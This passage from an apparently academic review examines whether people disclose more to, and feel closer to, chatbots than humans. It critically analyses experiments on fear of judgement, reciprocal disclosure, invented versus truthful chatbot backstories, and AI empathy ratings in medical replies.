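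The experiment was also too small to establish that the benefits were equal. With about 49 people believing they had each kind of partner, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Most effects in later, larger experiments are smaller. Even equal benefits wouldn't show how they came about, since people could feel both less judged and less understood by a chatbot, and the two effects could cancel out.

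### Low fear and low expectations

In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) report a pilot and six experiments with 3,341 participants in total. Drawing on mind perception theory, they argue that people fear an AI's judgement less than a person's but also expect less empathy from it, so a sympathetic reply pleasantly surprises them.

In the pilot, 199 employed American adults rated what they expected of people and of AI in general, on scales from 1 to 7. They rated the capacity to judge others negatively at 6.20 for people and 3.76 for AI, and the capacity for empathy at 6.41 for people and 2.69 for AI. The differences are very large, at 1.40 and 1.86 standard deviations. But the AI's score for judging is close to the middle of the scale, so many participants evidently thought a machine might judge them. They were more confident that it would lack empathy.

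The table gives the main results of the six experiments. Differences are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean lower scores with AI.

| Study | Who replied | Participants | Result with AI, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | A recording, supposedly from an AI or a coworker | 600 | Fear of negative evaluation −0.44, negative mood −0.28, anxiety −0.57, stress −0.37 |
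| 2 (2021) | The same recording, supposedly from an AI, a coworker or a hotline worker | 1,099 | Fear −0.34, negative mood −0.23, anxiety −0.30, stress −0.27 |
| 3 (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo or another participant | 448 | Fear −0.43, no significant difference in mood, anxiety or stress |
| 4 (2024) | GPT-4o, presented as an AI or a hotline worker | 499 | Empathy exceeded expectations by more (0.28) |
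| 5 (2024) | GPT-4o, presented as an AI or a hotline worker | 294 | Empathy exceeded expectations by more (0.35), support seemed more effective (0.33) |
| 6 (2024) | GPT-4o or another participant | 401 | No significant difference in how effective the support seemed |

In the first two studies, participants imagined that they worked in a university bookstore and had arrived late because of a traffic jam. They listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about how it made them feel, and then heard a supportive message. Everyone heard the same message, but those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged and felt better. In the second study, participants feared judgement about as much from a human coworker as from a stranger on a hotline. Gossip seems to have had little to do with this fear, since a coworker could gossip about them at work and the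 stranger couldn't.

The third study used real conversations. Participants described a recent bad encounter, such as one with a rude stranger in a restaurant or a disagreement with a coworker, and received a single reply from either OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo or another participant. They were again less afraid of being judged by the AI than by a person, but they felt no better after its reply than after a person's.

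Raveendhran and Foulk nevertheless conclude that lower fear improved well-being. They rely on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third measure, in this case fear. They had registered this analysis in advance and had not predicted an overall difference, because the quality of real replies varies. But if lower fear did make people feel better, something else about the AI's replies may have cancelled out the gain, since people felt no better overall. Participants also rated their fear and mood at about the same time, so feeling better may instead have made them worry less about being judged.

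There was also less fear for the AI to reduce in the third study than in the imagined scenario of the first. On a scale from 1 to 5, average fear was 3.45 after an imagined coworker's support in the first study, but 1.74 after a real stranger's reply in the third, compared with 1.39 with the AI. Confiding in an anonymous person online about a rude waiter is already fairly safe. A machine's advantage may be greater when someone has a serious secret and could otherwise tell only people who know them, but these experiments did not test that.

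The last three studies were about empathy. In Studies 4 and 5, everyone talked to GPT-4o, but some believed it was a person working on a support hotline. Participants rated its empathy from 0 (less than expected) to 100 (more than expected), with 50 meaning it matched their expectations. In Study 4, GPT-4o scored 71.9 when participants believed it was an AI and 65.5 when they believed it was a person.

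A person who expects almost nothing of a machine may be impressed by a reply that would be ordinary from a friend, so these scores don't show that participants found the AI more empathic. This is close to Altman and Taylor's comparison level, the standard that past experience sets for satisfaction. It suggests that the advantage could shrink as people get used to sympathetic machines. Raveendhran and Foulk raise this possibility themselves.

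The explanation has a weakness, though. Before the conversation, participants in Study 4 rated people's capacity for empathy at 6.18 out of 7, which left little room for a pleasant surprise. Yet they still said the supposed hotline worker had been more empathic than they expected. People's beliefs about what humans are capable of probably differ from their expectations of a stranger in a chat window, and the theory depends on those expectations.

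In Study 5, which Raveendhran and Foulk did not preregister, participants thought the AI's support was more effective than support supposedly from a person. Participants did not think the AI's support was more effective in Study 6, which used real people. The mediation analysis again supported an effect through exceeded expectations, but the confidence interval for that effect (0.002 to 0.31) barely excluded zero.

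Raveendhran and Foulk also checked whether people wrote differently to an AI. In all four studies with real conversations, they counted words expressing negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness, and found no significant differences. Participants in Study 5 said they could express negative emotions more freely with the supposed AI (3.43 against 2.91), but their messages contained no more emotional language. Word counts are a crude measure of disclosure, since "I cheated on the exam" is private but contains no emotional words. Still, the result shows that feeling less afraid does not necessarily lead people to reveal more.

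All the participants were employed adults in the United States, recruited online, and they talked about minor incidents. They rated their feelings immediately afterwards, so the study does not show how long the effects last. Raveendhran and Foulk did not check whether people believed what they were told about their partner, because asking might have influenced the conversation. They also could not tell whether people felt safe because they thought an AI was incapable of judging them, or because they thought it could but had no social motive to. The difference will matter more as models become better at judging people's behaviour. Someone who feels safe because she thinks a chatbot can't notice her mistakes may become more guarded once it starts pointing them out.

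Raveendhran and Foulk cite research on "undersociality", which found that people underestimate how willing and helpful others will be when asked for support. Dana may choose a chatbot to avoid burdening Ruth, even though Ruth would have been glad to help. Social penetration theory would still predict her choice, because it concerns the drawbacks people expect. But some of the chatbot's advantage over a person would then come from people misjudging how others will respond.

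### The company on the other side

Confiding in a chatbot also carries a privacy risk that confiding in a friend does not. In February and March 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners. Most of the users mainly used Replika. Chiu and Foote borrow a distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns what other people learn about someone, and vertical privacy, which concerns what companies and governments learn. On social media, a friend is separate from the company that runs the platform. A companion chatbot belongs to the company that collects the data, so anything a user tells the chatbot also goes to the company.

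The users felt safe with the chatbot. One found it easier to confide in Replika than in friends, because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you." Many were more careful about the company behind it, so they chose what to share and tried to protect personal information, although many were unsure how much control they had over it or felt powerless. One participant talked about relationships, sex and secrets in the "medium range," but held back the deepest secrets. Some users found that a humanlike chatbot led them to share more than they had intended.

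Chiu and Foote interpret this using communication privacy management theory, which the communication researcher Sandra Petronio developed to explain how people control private information. In this theory, people regard such information as their own, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner. The two then need rules about who else may know. Dana can ask Ruth not to tell anyone at the office, and Ruth would risk their friendship if she told someone anyway. Dana has no comparable relationship with a software company. She can delete a chat or leave out her employer's name, but she can't easily find out whether anyone has kept a copy.

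Fifteen interviews can show what users do to protect themselves but not how common it is, and the researchers recruited some participants from a Replika forum, where people may be unusually attached to their chatbots. Replika users also have a longer history with the same chatbot than most participants in experiments. *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) measured what people actually disclosed. Privacy concerns could reduce disclosure, but less so when the information was highly sensitive. Trusting the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more. The factors that explained what people intended to share also differed from those that explained what they shared.

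It is odd that privacy concerns matter less for more sensitive information, since a leak would do more harm. One possible explanation is that people with a serious problem need help more, so the expected reward grows faster than the risk. Another is that people stop weighing risk against reward once they are upset. Social penetration theory is compatible with only the first explanation.

### A stranger on the train

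People usually reveal more as a relationship develops. A long-recognized exception is that they sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they would never tell a friend, because they don't expect to see the stranger again. A chatbot that forgot every conversation could be even safer than the stranger, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which may make them feel more like friends.

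Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) compared the two in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. Participants talked to a chatbot in two sessions over two days. For one group, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember them and get to know them, and it displayed the first conversation above the second. For the other group, it introduced itself each time as a friendly stranger that would remember nothing. It asked about loneliness and lost relationships in one session, and about subjects such as music, films and cooking in the other.

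When the chatbot asked about loneliness in the first session, people were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion. When it asked about hobbies first, comfort did not differ significantly, but people who had the companion enjoyed the conversations more and were keener to continue. Participants commented that the stranger gave them anonymity and made them feel less judged. Some found the companion intrusive unless they had first built rapport by talking about something harmless.

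People therefore responded to the companion much as Altman and Taylor would expect them to respond to a new acquaintance. They were uncomfortable when it asked intimate questions too soon, and more welcoming when it started with small talk. The stranger's questions didn't cause this problem because people had no future relationship with it to protect. A machine can apparently play either role, depending on how it introduces itself.

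However, besides saying it would forget, the stranger told participants that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement, which may be why some reported feeling less judged. The experiment also measured how people felt about disclosing, which the earlier studies suggest is a poor guide to how much they disclose. The stranger's promise to forget was not entirely true, because the researchers logged the messages in both groups, although they did not read them. Participants had to rely on what the chatbot told them about its memory, as users of commercial chatbots usually must.

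### New values or a new mechanism

However, in an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, people disclosed more when they believed that a chatbot was human. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that these participants also found the conversation more emotionally supportive.

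This seems to contradict the interviews with SimSensei, but social penetration theory can explain both. People may have feared the hidden observer's judgement in one experiment and valued a human partner's support more in the other. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. To test it, researchers would need to ask people before the conversation what they expect to gain and lose by disclosing, and use the answers to predict whom they will tell.

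The theory predicts that if people choose machines to avoid judgement, the preference should be strongest for shameful secrets and among self-conscious people, and weak or absent when the listener's opinion matters little. This prediction is harder to adjust than the theory's others, and the findings on stigmatised behaviour, social anxiety and public self-consciousness all fit it. So people probably do weigh rewards and costs when they confide in a machine, though the values differ and the theory has to count the company that runs the machine as a second listener.

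Altman and Taylor's account of how disclosure becomes less risky applies less well to machines. Between people, the risk falls as a friend responds well to small confidences and earns larger ones. With a machine, the risk of judgement may be low from the first message, simply because of what people believe about machines. So what Dana tells Ruth is a reasonable guide to how close they are, but a secret she tells a chatbot on the first evening may mean only that she doesn't care what it thinks. Rupprechter and colleagues' proposal to study relationships with AI through the depth of what people say in their chats would have to allow for this.

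## Whether closeness grows when the machine discloses too

Ruth answered Dana's news with a story about losing a job herself. A chatbot has no such story, but it can describe itself as a machine, make up a human past, or say nothing about itself. Researchers have tried all three. Their experiments test two links in Altman and Taylor's theory: whether a machine's disclosures lead people to disclose more, and whether the exchange makes people feel closer to it.

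### Computers that described themselves

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested the first link with a computer that interviewed people through text alone, moving from casual to very intimate questions. People revealed more to a computer that disclosed something about itself before asking, and they found it more attractive as a partner. They were also more likely to reveal intimate things when the questions gradually became more personal, as Altman and Taylor would expect. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange with a computer affected how people behaved in later interactions.

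People seem to reciprocate a disclosure even when it carried no risk, as when the computer in Moon's study described itself. Nass and Moon would say that the disclosure triggered a social script. A less social explanation is that a disclosure shows people what kind of answer the interviewer wants. Someone who has just read a frank remark may write a frank one back, much as people copy the length and tone of a sample answer on a form.

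In *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, Kang and Gratch (2014) adapted Moon's interview for spoken conversation. They recruited 171 people in Los Angeles to answer ten questions, starting with their age and ending with the last time they were sexually aroused. Some interviewers disclosed something before every question, some stopped after the first three, and some only described the question to come. The interviewer was either an animated figure that nodded in response to the speaker, a figure that never nodded, or a voice alone.

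The researchers had the interviewer disclose facts about being a machine because they wanted to avoid the ethical problem of inventing a human life story for it. Before asking what people felt guilty about, it said that it sometimes crashed at inconvenient moments. Before asking about death, it said that newer software would probably replace it within a year or two.

People were less embarrassed when the interviewer disclosed throughout than when it disclosed nothing (2.5 against 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 8), and they felt more strongly that they were in the conversation together (4.5 against 3.5). They also reported fewer negative emotions. But Kang and Gratch report that people found the interviewer less likable when it disclosed a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the other ratings, and they don't specify which end of the scale was favourable.

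The effect on what people revealed was weaker than Moon's result would suggest. Two coders sorted each person's remarks by depth, using Altman and Taylor's layers. For the middle layer, which covers attitudes and wishes, the average score was 33.2 when the interviewer disclosed throughout, 29.1 when it disclosed nothing and 23.5 when it stopped after three questions. Only the difference between 33.2 and 23.5 was clearly significant. An interviewer that starts disclosing and then stops may draw out less than one that never discloses. When there was only a voice, people revealed most to the interviewer that disclosed nothing. The interviewer's disclosures had no significant effect on the deepest layer, which includes fears and shame.

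### Three weeks with a chatbot that opened up

A single interview leaves little time for a relationship to develop. In *I Hear You, I Feel You*, Lee, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) had 47 students in Japan chat with a scripted chatbot on Facebook Messenger for about eight minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot, playing a counsellor, asked the students about their mood and activities each day and added two sensitive questions every second day, such as whether anyone had ever abused them or how they would prefer to die.

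The chatbot disclosed only during a separate session of small talk, where one group heard deeper thoughts and feelings and a second heard more general remarks. A third group had no small talk. The chatbot asked all three groups the same sensitive questions and gave the same brief acknowledgements, such as "I understand". So if students' answers differed between groups, the cause was something that had happened earlier, not what the chatbot had just said.

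Students who heard the deepest disclosures wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, followed by those who heard general remarks. Both groups also expressed more feelings than the group without small talk. The three groups disclosed at similar depth in the first week, then gradually diverged from about the ninth day. They did not differ significantly in their disclosure of facts at any point. The diary studies by Laurenceau and colleagues found a similar difference between emotions and facts.

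Reported intimacy also rose among students who heard deep disclosures, from 4.93 after the first week to 5.87 after the third on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group without small talk, the change from 4.43 to 4.75 was not significant. Trust did not rise significantly in any group.

The third group had neither the small talk nor the disclosures, so comparing it with the first group can't separate their effects. Those students also spent less time with the chatbot, and some said it was like filling in the same survey every day. Comparing deep disclosures with general remarks is fairer, since both groups discussed the same topics. Students who heard the deeper disclosures gave longer answers to the sensitive questions, but there was no significant difference in how much feeling they expressed. Intimacy rose by 0.94 points with deep disclosures and 0.75 with general remarks. With about 15 students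 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but much of the benefit may have come from simply having an ordinary conversation.

In interviews afterwards, one student said it seemed only right to answer the chatbot's questions seriously because it had shared its own experiences. This suggests that people can feel some obligation to a machine, even though it gave up nothing by disclosing. Another student in the same group was disappointed that the chatbot never reacted to what students told it, and concluded that it did not care.

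When students wrote about their daily mood and activities rather than answering sensitive questions, the chatbot's disclosures made their entries longer but no deeper, and all groups expressed fewer feelings as the weeks passed. Perhaps a chatbot's disclosures mainly help when people are unsure whether to answer.

Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, found that a chatbot's disclosures can help in assessing stress. Their chatbot told students about its own worries before asking about theirs, and they compared it with an otherwise identical chatbot that did not disclose. Stress ratings based on the conversations came within one point of a standard questionnaire 94 percent of the time with the disclosing chatbot and 86 percent with the other. Students who talked to the disclosing chatbot also described the causes of their stress more concretely. Disclosures would have this effect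 if they worked as examples, but reciprocity would also produce more concrete answers.

### Asking questions instead

*I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2022) compared the language of people and a chatbot in the same conversations. Sixty participants, most of them Dutch, each chatted seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, a scripted social chatbot later renamed Kuki. The researchers divided all 420 conversations into single statements and coded each one.

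| Share of each side's statements, unless marked | People | Mitsuku |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosures | 25% | 23% |
| Depth of disclosures (1 to 3) | 1.63 | 1.20 |
| Disclosures that answered a question or a disclosure | 16% | 9% |
| Questions | 21% | 28% |
| Follow-up questions | 4% | 8% |
| Humour | 1% | 3% |

The chatbot talked about itself almost as often as people did, but in less depth. It was less likely to answer a disclosure with one of its own and asked more questions instead. It expressed empathy about as often as people did, but it also gave many replies that did not fit the conversation.

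People disclosed more in conversations where Mitsuku asked more questions, and their answers were more intimate when its questions were more intimate. Its own disclosures did not predict how often people reciprocated. They may have predicted deeper disclosures from people, but the relationship varied too much between people to be significant. None of these relationships changed over the seven conversations.

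This is a problem for the idea that chatbots need to disclose for people to open up. A direct question gives someone permission to talk and a topic to talk about, and a chatbot doesn't need a past to ask one. Ruth, too, could have asked Dana how long she had wanted the job instead of talking about herself. But Croes and colleagues did not assign people to chatbots that disclosed more or less, so talkative users may have prompted different replies from Mitsuku. They also measured questions and disclosures as shares of everything Mitsuku wrote, so a higher share of questions left less room for disclosures, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The experiments by Moon and by Kang and Gratch provide better evidence that disclosure has a separate effect, because every participant got the same questions. Lee and colleagues also kept the sensitive questions the same for everyone.

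Croes and colleagues suggest that Mitsuku's failure to reciprocate may have hindered the relationship, but they did not measure how close people felt to the chatbot. People can answer questions at length without growing close to the person asking, as patients do with doctors.

### Disclosure without support

A disclosure can also go wrong. If Ruth had immediately started talking about losing her own job, Dana might have felt that Ruth was changing the subject. In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021), Jingbo Meng and Yue Dai reported an online experiment in which people discussed something stressful in their lives with a chatbot or a human partner. The partner offered emotional support, disclosed something similar about itself, did both, or did neither.

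Emotional support reduced stress and worry by making the partner seem supportive, and this effect was stronger when the partner was human. Worry fell further when the partner offered support and also self-disclosed. But a chatbot that self-disclosed without offering support reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress.

Reis and Shaver's model explains this better than a simple norm of reciprocity does. A chatbot that answers Dana's news with a story about itself satisfies the norm, but it may also give her the impression that it wasn't listening. The student who complained that Lee and colleagues' chatbot never reacted was also missing a sense that it was listening.

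### Fast Friends with prewritten answers

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether people grow as close to an AI as to a person, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They ran two experiments at the same time in 2024, with 492 students in Germany, using a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure that lasted about 15 minutes. Participants typed answers to eight questions and read their partner's answer after each one. The questions were either deep talk, on topics such as their most treasured memory, or small talk, on topics such as their favourite season.

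The researchers had collected all of the partner's answers beforehand and added random delays to make the conversation seem live. For the human answers, they brought 20 students into a laboratory, told them they were paired with someone in the same room, and used the answers of six of them. For the AI answers, they asked Google's PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, to invent six students aged 25 and answer as them. They used a one-sentence prompt and did not ask for warmth or openness.

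In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was a person. They rated closeness with pictures of overlapping circles, this time nine instead of seven. After deep talk, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's answers and 3.85 with the human ones, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, it averaged 3.82 with the AI's answers and 4.33 with the human ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

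To find out why, Kleinert and colleagues used software to count words about the self, emotions and social life, which they treated as a measure of self-disclosure. Such words made up 38.0 percent of the AI's deep-talk answers and 32.3 percent of the human ones. Participants whose partners used more of these words felt closer to them (a correlation of .24) and used slightly more such words themselves (.18). But participants' own disclosure did not significantly predict how close they felt (.12). The researchers say in their discussion section that it did, which contradicts their results.

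The missing link between participants' own disclosures and closeness matters for the theory, because both the diary studies and Collins and Miller's meta-analysis found that such disclosures count. Here, only what participants read was linked to closeness, which is more like a reader warming to the narrator of a memoir. Participants' own disclosures could still have a small effect, but counting words is a poor way to detect it. "The cheque bounced again" scores zero, though it reveals more than "I love my happy family", which scores very high.

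The evidence that the AI's disclosures caused the closeness is also thin. There were only twelve deep-talk partners, six human and six AI, and the two groups differed in more than their use of such words. The AI's answers may have been more fluent, more positive or better organised. Any of these differences could have made participants feel closer, and the study cannot show which did, because its 164 participants shared only twelve sets of answers.

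The small-talk answers, which Kleinert and colleagues also published, suggest one such difference. The AI's three female characters all like getting up early because it gives them more of the day, and its three male characters all like staying up late. Two of its characters give almost the same reasons for loving spring. The human answers are less tidy and more particular. One man wonders what pizza ice cream would taste like, and another thinks the best flavours already exist. Such quirks may help more in small talk than in answers about memories and friendship, where the earnest fluency that language models produce easily may be an advantage.

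The human writers may also have held back because they believed that a stranger in the same room would soon read their answers. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people are guarded about emotional topics because a listener might respond badly or misuse what they learn, and that these risks don't apply to an AI. If so, the AI wrote more openly than people who were protecting themselves from a stranger. Friends like Ruth have less need to do that, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI would compare with them.

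### How large the AI's advantage was

The deep-talk advantage looks smaller given the two groups' starting scores. Participants first rated closeness after three warm-up questions about the partner's name, home and studies. Subtracting the reported increases from the final scores shows that the groups already differed at that point, even though everyone with a given character had read the same warm-up answers, whether a person or the AI had written the rest.

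| Answers | Start (calculated) | Increase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep talk, AI | 3.15 | 1.33 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk, human | 2.78 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| Small talk, AI | 2.83 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Small talk, human | 3.20 | 1.13 | 4.33 |

More than half of the final gap in deep talk (0.37 of 0.63 points) existed before participants had read any answer that differed between the groups, so that part was presumably due to chance. The remaining 0.26 points are too small a difference to be convincing with about 80 people in each group. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to compare only the final scores, because first impressions affect the earlier rating. That concern is reasonable when partners make different first impressions, but here they made the same one.

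A more modest but more secure finding is that, across both kinds of conversation, closeness increased about as much with the AI's answers as with human ones. The researchers' statistical tests supported a negligible difference over even a small-to-medium one. The model was already outdated when they submitted the paper, but its answers had this effect on strangers provided they believed a person had written them.

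Deep talk had no overall advantage over small talk either (4.17 against 4.06). That advantage was the main effect of the original Fast Friends experiment, but it did not appear here even when people had written the answers. In the text version, participants spent a third as much time as in the original, could not see or hear their partner, and never received a reply to anything they had said.

The missing replies are probably the most important. Someone could describe the death of a parent and then read about the partner's favourite holiday. On Reis and Shaver's account, removing replies should reduce the closeness produced by deep talk more than that produced by small talk, where little depends on being understood. The experiment did not reproduce the human effect between people, so it is a limited test of whether the theory applies to AI. Closeness still rose by about a point without any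 responsiveness. Either reading someone's disclosures is enough to create some closeness, or people report feeling closer to anyone they have just spent 15 minutes with.

### When the partner was openly an AI

In the second study, Kleinert and colleagues told 170 more participants that they would have the deep talk with an AI. About half read the AI's answers, and half read the human-written ones. The researchers compared these participants with those from the first study who had read the same answers but believed a person wrote them.

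Participants who thought their partner was an AI felt less close afterwards (3.72 against 4.17), but their closeness still rose by 1.03 points during the conversation, compared with 1.21 for those who thought it was a person. Believing the partner was an AI therefore seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed its growth. Participants wrote slightly less to a supposed AI (an average of 182 words against 198), and those who wrote more felt closer. The proportion of self-disclosing words was the same. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation, although people may also write less because they already feel less close to their partner.

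The paper's full title says that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It requires the AI's advantage to be significantly smaller under the AI label than under the human one, and the test for that difference was not significant. The study does show that people can come to feel closer to something they believe is an AI.

However, the supposed AI introduced itself as Anna, a 25-year-old law student living in a shared flat in Freiburg, just after participants had learned that they would be talking to an AI. Some of the lower closeness may have been a reaction to a machine making obviously false claims about itself. An AI that talked about being an AI might have made participants feel closer to it, or it might have had nothing to say on topics such as its most treasured memory.

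### Invented pasts and true limits

Designers who want a chatbot to reciprocate must choose between invented and true disclosures, a choice that theories of human communication didn't need to address. A chatbot has to invent any story about its childhood, but it can be truthful about its limits, as when it tells Dana that it has never had a job to lose and may be missing something about how that feels. If true disclosures bring people as close as invented ones do, designers don't need to deceive users.

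People often seem to want invented disclosures from a machine. *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of museum visitors' conversations with an animated soldier. Almost 97 percent of the visitors' questions treated him as human, and 3 percent were about the technology.

Bickmore, Schulman and Yin (2009), in *Engagement vs. Deceit*, tested whether giving a machine an invented life has drawbacks. Their animated exercise counsellor talked to users daily, telling some of them stories about its own life and others stories about people it knew. Users enjoyed the stories more when the counsellor told them as its own, and were more likely to talk to it. They did not find the counsellor significantly more dishonest.

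This shows that users did not mind, but not whether anyone deceived them. People who see an animated figure on a screen may take its autobiography as fiction, as they do with a character in a film, or they may never think about it. Aylett (2023), in *Embodied conversational agents*, contrasts two views. Bickmore and colleagues hold that the extent of the deception is unclear and that it may not upset users. A speaker named Fisk took a stricter view at a robotics conference in 2022, warning against promoting robots as companions capable of meaningful interaction, since they cannot have emotions. Aylett also asks whether it is right to use such a system to encourage people to disclose sensitive information, and whether a good outcome would excuse the deception. Those questions are pressing for Lee and colleagues' chatbot, whose human-style disclosures led students to write more about abuse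 and death.

Nasihati Gilani and colleagues came closer to comparing true disclosures with invented ones. Sixty people swapped stories with two characters, one who told stories about himself and one who told stories about an acquaintance. The characters had a human identity for some participants and were openly artificial for others. When asked about meeting celebrities, the human version of one character described queuing for a football player's autograph, while the artificial version described chatting with the same player and keeping the conversation logs.

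Overall, participants did not significantly prefer either identity. They said they had shared more personal information with the character who talked about himself (3.92 against 3.65 on a five-point scale), and his identity made no apparent difference. This counts against the idea that disclosures work only as examples, because a story about an acquaintance is just as good an example. But people felt more rapport with the character who talked about himself only when he claimed to have a human life. A character with an artificial identity may therefore get people to share without helping the relationship as much, though this is tentative because only 20 people saw each version.

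The same paper mentions an experiment with a small robot that coached people in exercise. The robot presented itself either as a traveller from another planet or, truthfully, as a robot, and the researchers found no difference in how people rated it or how active they were. But the traveller story is so obviously fictional that the experiment hardly tests whether a believable lie works better than the truth.

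A machine presented as artificial can still make false claims about itself. Kang and Gratch's interviewer accurately said that it could not play sports or walk down the street, but it also claimed to be proud that its designers had modelled its face on Brad Pitt's, and to feel furious when people treated it as a mere machine. Some of its most personal remarks were therefore the least likely to be true, and the experiment cannot show whether the accurate ones would have worked alone.

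A machine can admit its mistakes, a disclosure that is both true and somewhat personal. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Margaret Traeger and colleagues had 153 people play a cooperative game in groups of three, each group with a small robot. After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, made a neutral one or stayed silent. The vulnerable remarks included admissions of mistakes, personal stories and jokes.

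In groups with the vulnerable robot, people talked to each other considerably more, shared the conversation somewhat more equally and thought better of their group. Perhaps the robot's admissions made it easier for people to admit their own mistakes, though its jokes and stories may also have contributed. The results support the idea that disclosure invites openness, but the openness was mostly between the humans, so the experiment is weaker evidence about closeness to the robot.

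The evidence that a machine's disclosure leads people to disclose is better than the evidence that it makes them feel closer to the machine. Moon's computer got people to open up without pretending to be human, whereas the clearest increases in closeness come from Lee and colleagues' chatbot, which spoke as a human counsellor would, and from Kleinert and colleagues' imaginary students. A fair test would use people who know they are talking to an AI. The AI would tell them an invented human story, an equally personal truth about itself, or nothing about itself, and would respond equally well to what they say in each case. The truthful disclosure would be the hardest to write, because Ruth's story is personal mostly because she lost something, and it is not obvious what a chatbot could truthfully say that would match it.

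## Whether a warm reply from an AI makes people feel understood

Participants in Kleinert and colleagues' version of Fast Friends never received a reply to anything they wrote. But in Reis and Shaver's model, the reply matters most. Dana grows closer to a listener whose answer makes her feel understood, validated and cared for. To test this with AI, researchers need to vary how a chatbot responds to what people tell it.

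### A warm chatbot and a factual one

In the first experiment of *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026), 163 people in Italy chatted by text with a language model for eight minutes about anything they liked. Background instructions made one version of the chatbot "relational" (warm, empathetic and humanlike) and another "non-relational" (factual, task-focused and free of emotional language). A third version kept its default style.

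People who talked to the relational chatbot found it more humanlike and empathic, and felt closer to it, than people who talked to the default or factual versions. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that they also felt a stronger sense of belonging afterward. The default version scored about the same as the factual one, so fluent conversation alone did not produce these effects. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have become warmer over time, so today's default style might do better.

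In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal questions adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure, and it replied in either the relational or the non-relational style. The warm, relational style again made people feel closer to the chatbot. The depth of the questions affected closeness only indirectly. Deeper questions led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more thought the chatbot was more responsive, and people who thought it was more responsive felt closer to it.

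The indirect route makes sense because a deep question only gets people to say something that the chatbot can then understand or miss. Asking Dana about her biggest disappointment this year achieves little if the chatbot answers her with a list of job sites. If it asks for her favourite season instead, there is little for even a very warm reply to validate.

Telari and colleagues' results fit Reis and Shaver's model at every step, but the evidence is stronger for some steps. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style and the depth of its questions. They could not assign how much people disclosed to the chatbot or how responsive people found it, so the order of those steps is an assumption. Someone who felt understood early on may have opened up more as a result, and someone who enjoyed the chat may have rated everything highly.

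The instructions also made the chatbot both warm and humanlike, so people may have felt closer partly because it seemed more like a person. To separate the two, an experimenter could compare a chatbot whose replies are warm but miss the point with one whose replies are plain but address it. The samples were fairly small too. The second experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall effect of depth only if that effect was about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a modest overall effect of deep questions.

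### Doctors on Reddit

These experiments compare one chatbot with another, but many more studies compare an AI's replies with people's, usually by showing both to a third person. The best known is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each answered by a verified doctor, and gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Health professionals rated both replies without knowing who had written them. They rated 45 percent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5 percent of the doctors'.

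One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor wrote that it would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained at length how to rinse the eye and when to get help. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the doctor's scored 2.33.

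The doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot's. They may not have been trying to sound kind. The raters also co-wrote the paper, and could perhaps have guessed from the length which reply was the chatbot's.

### The average of thirteen studies

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 such studies and pooled 13 of them, all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The chatbots' replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy than the human replies (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). At that difference, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human reply about 73 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of about 65 to 80 percent.

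The average hides large differences between studies, as a selection of the results shows.

| Who wrote the human replies | Chatbot | Chatbot's advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answering patients' complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Doctors on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Mental health professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
| Reception nurses | GPT-3.5, with human supervision | 0.79 |
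| Hospital staff writing to their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
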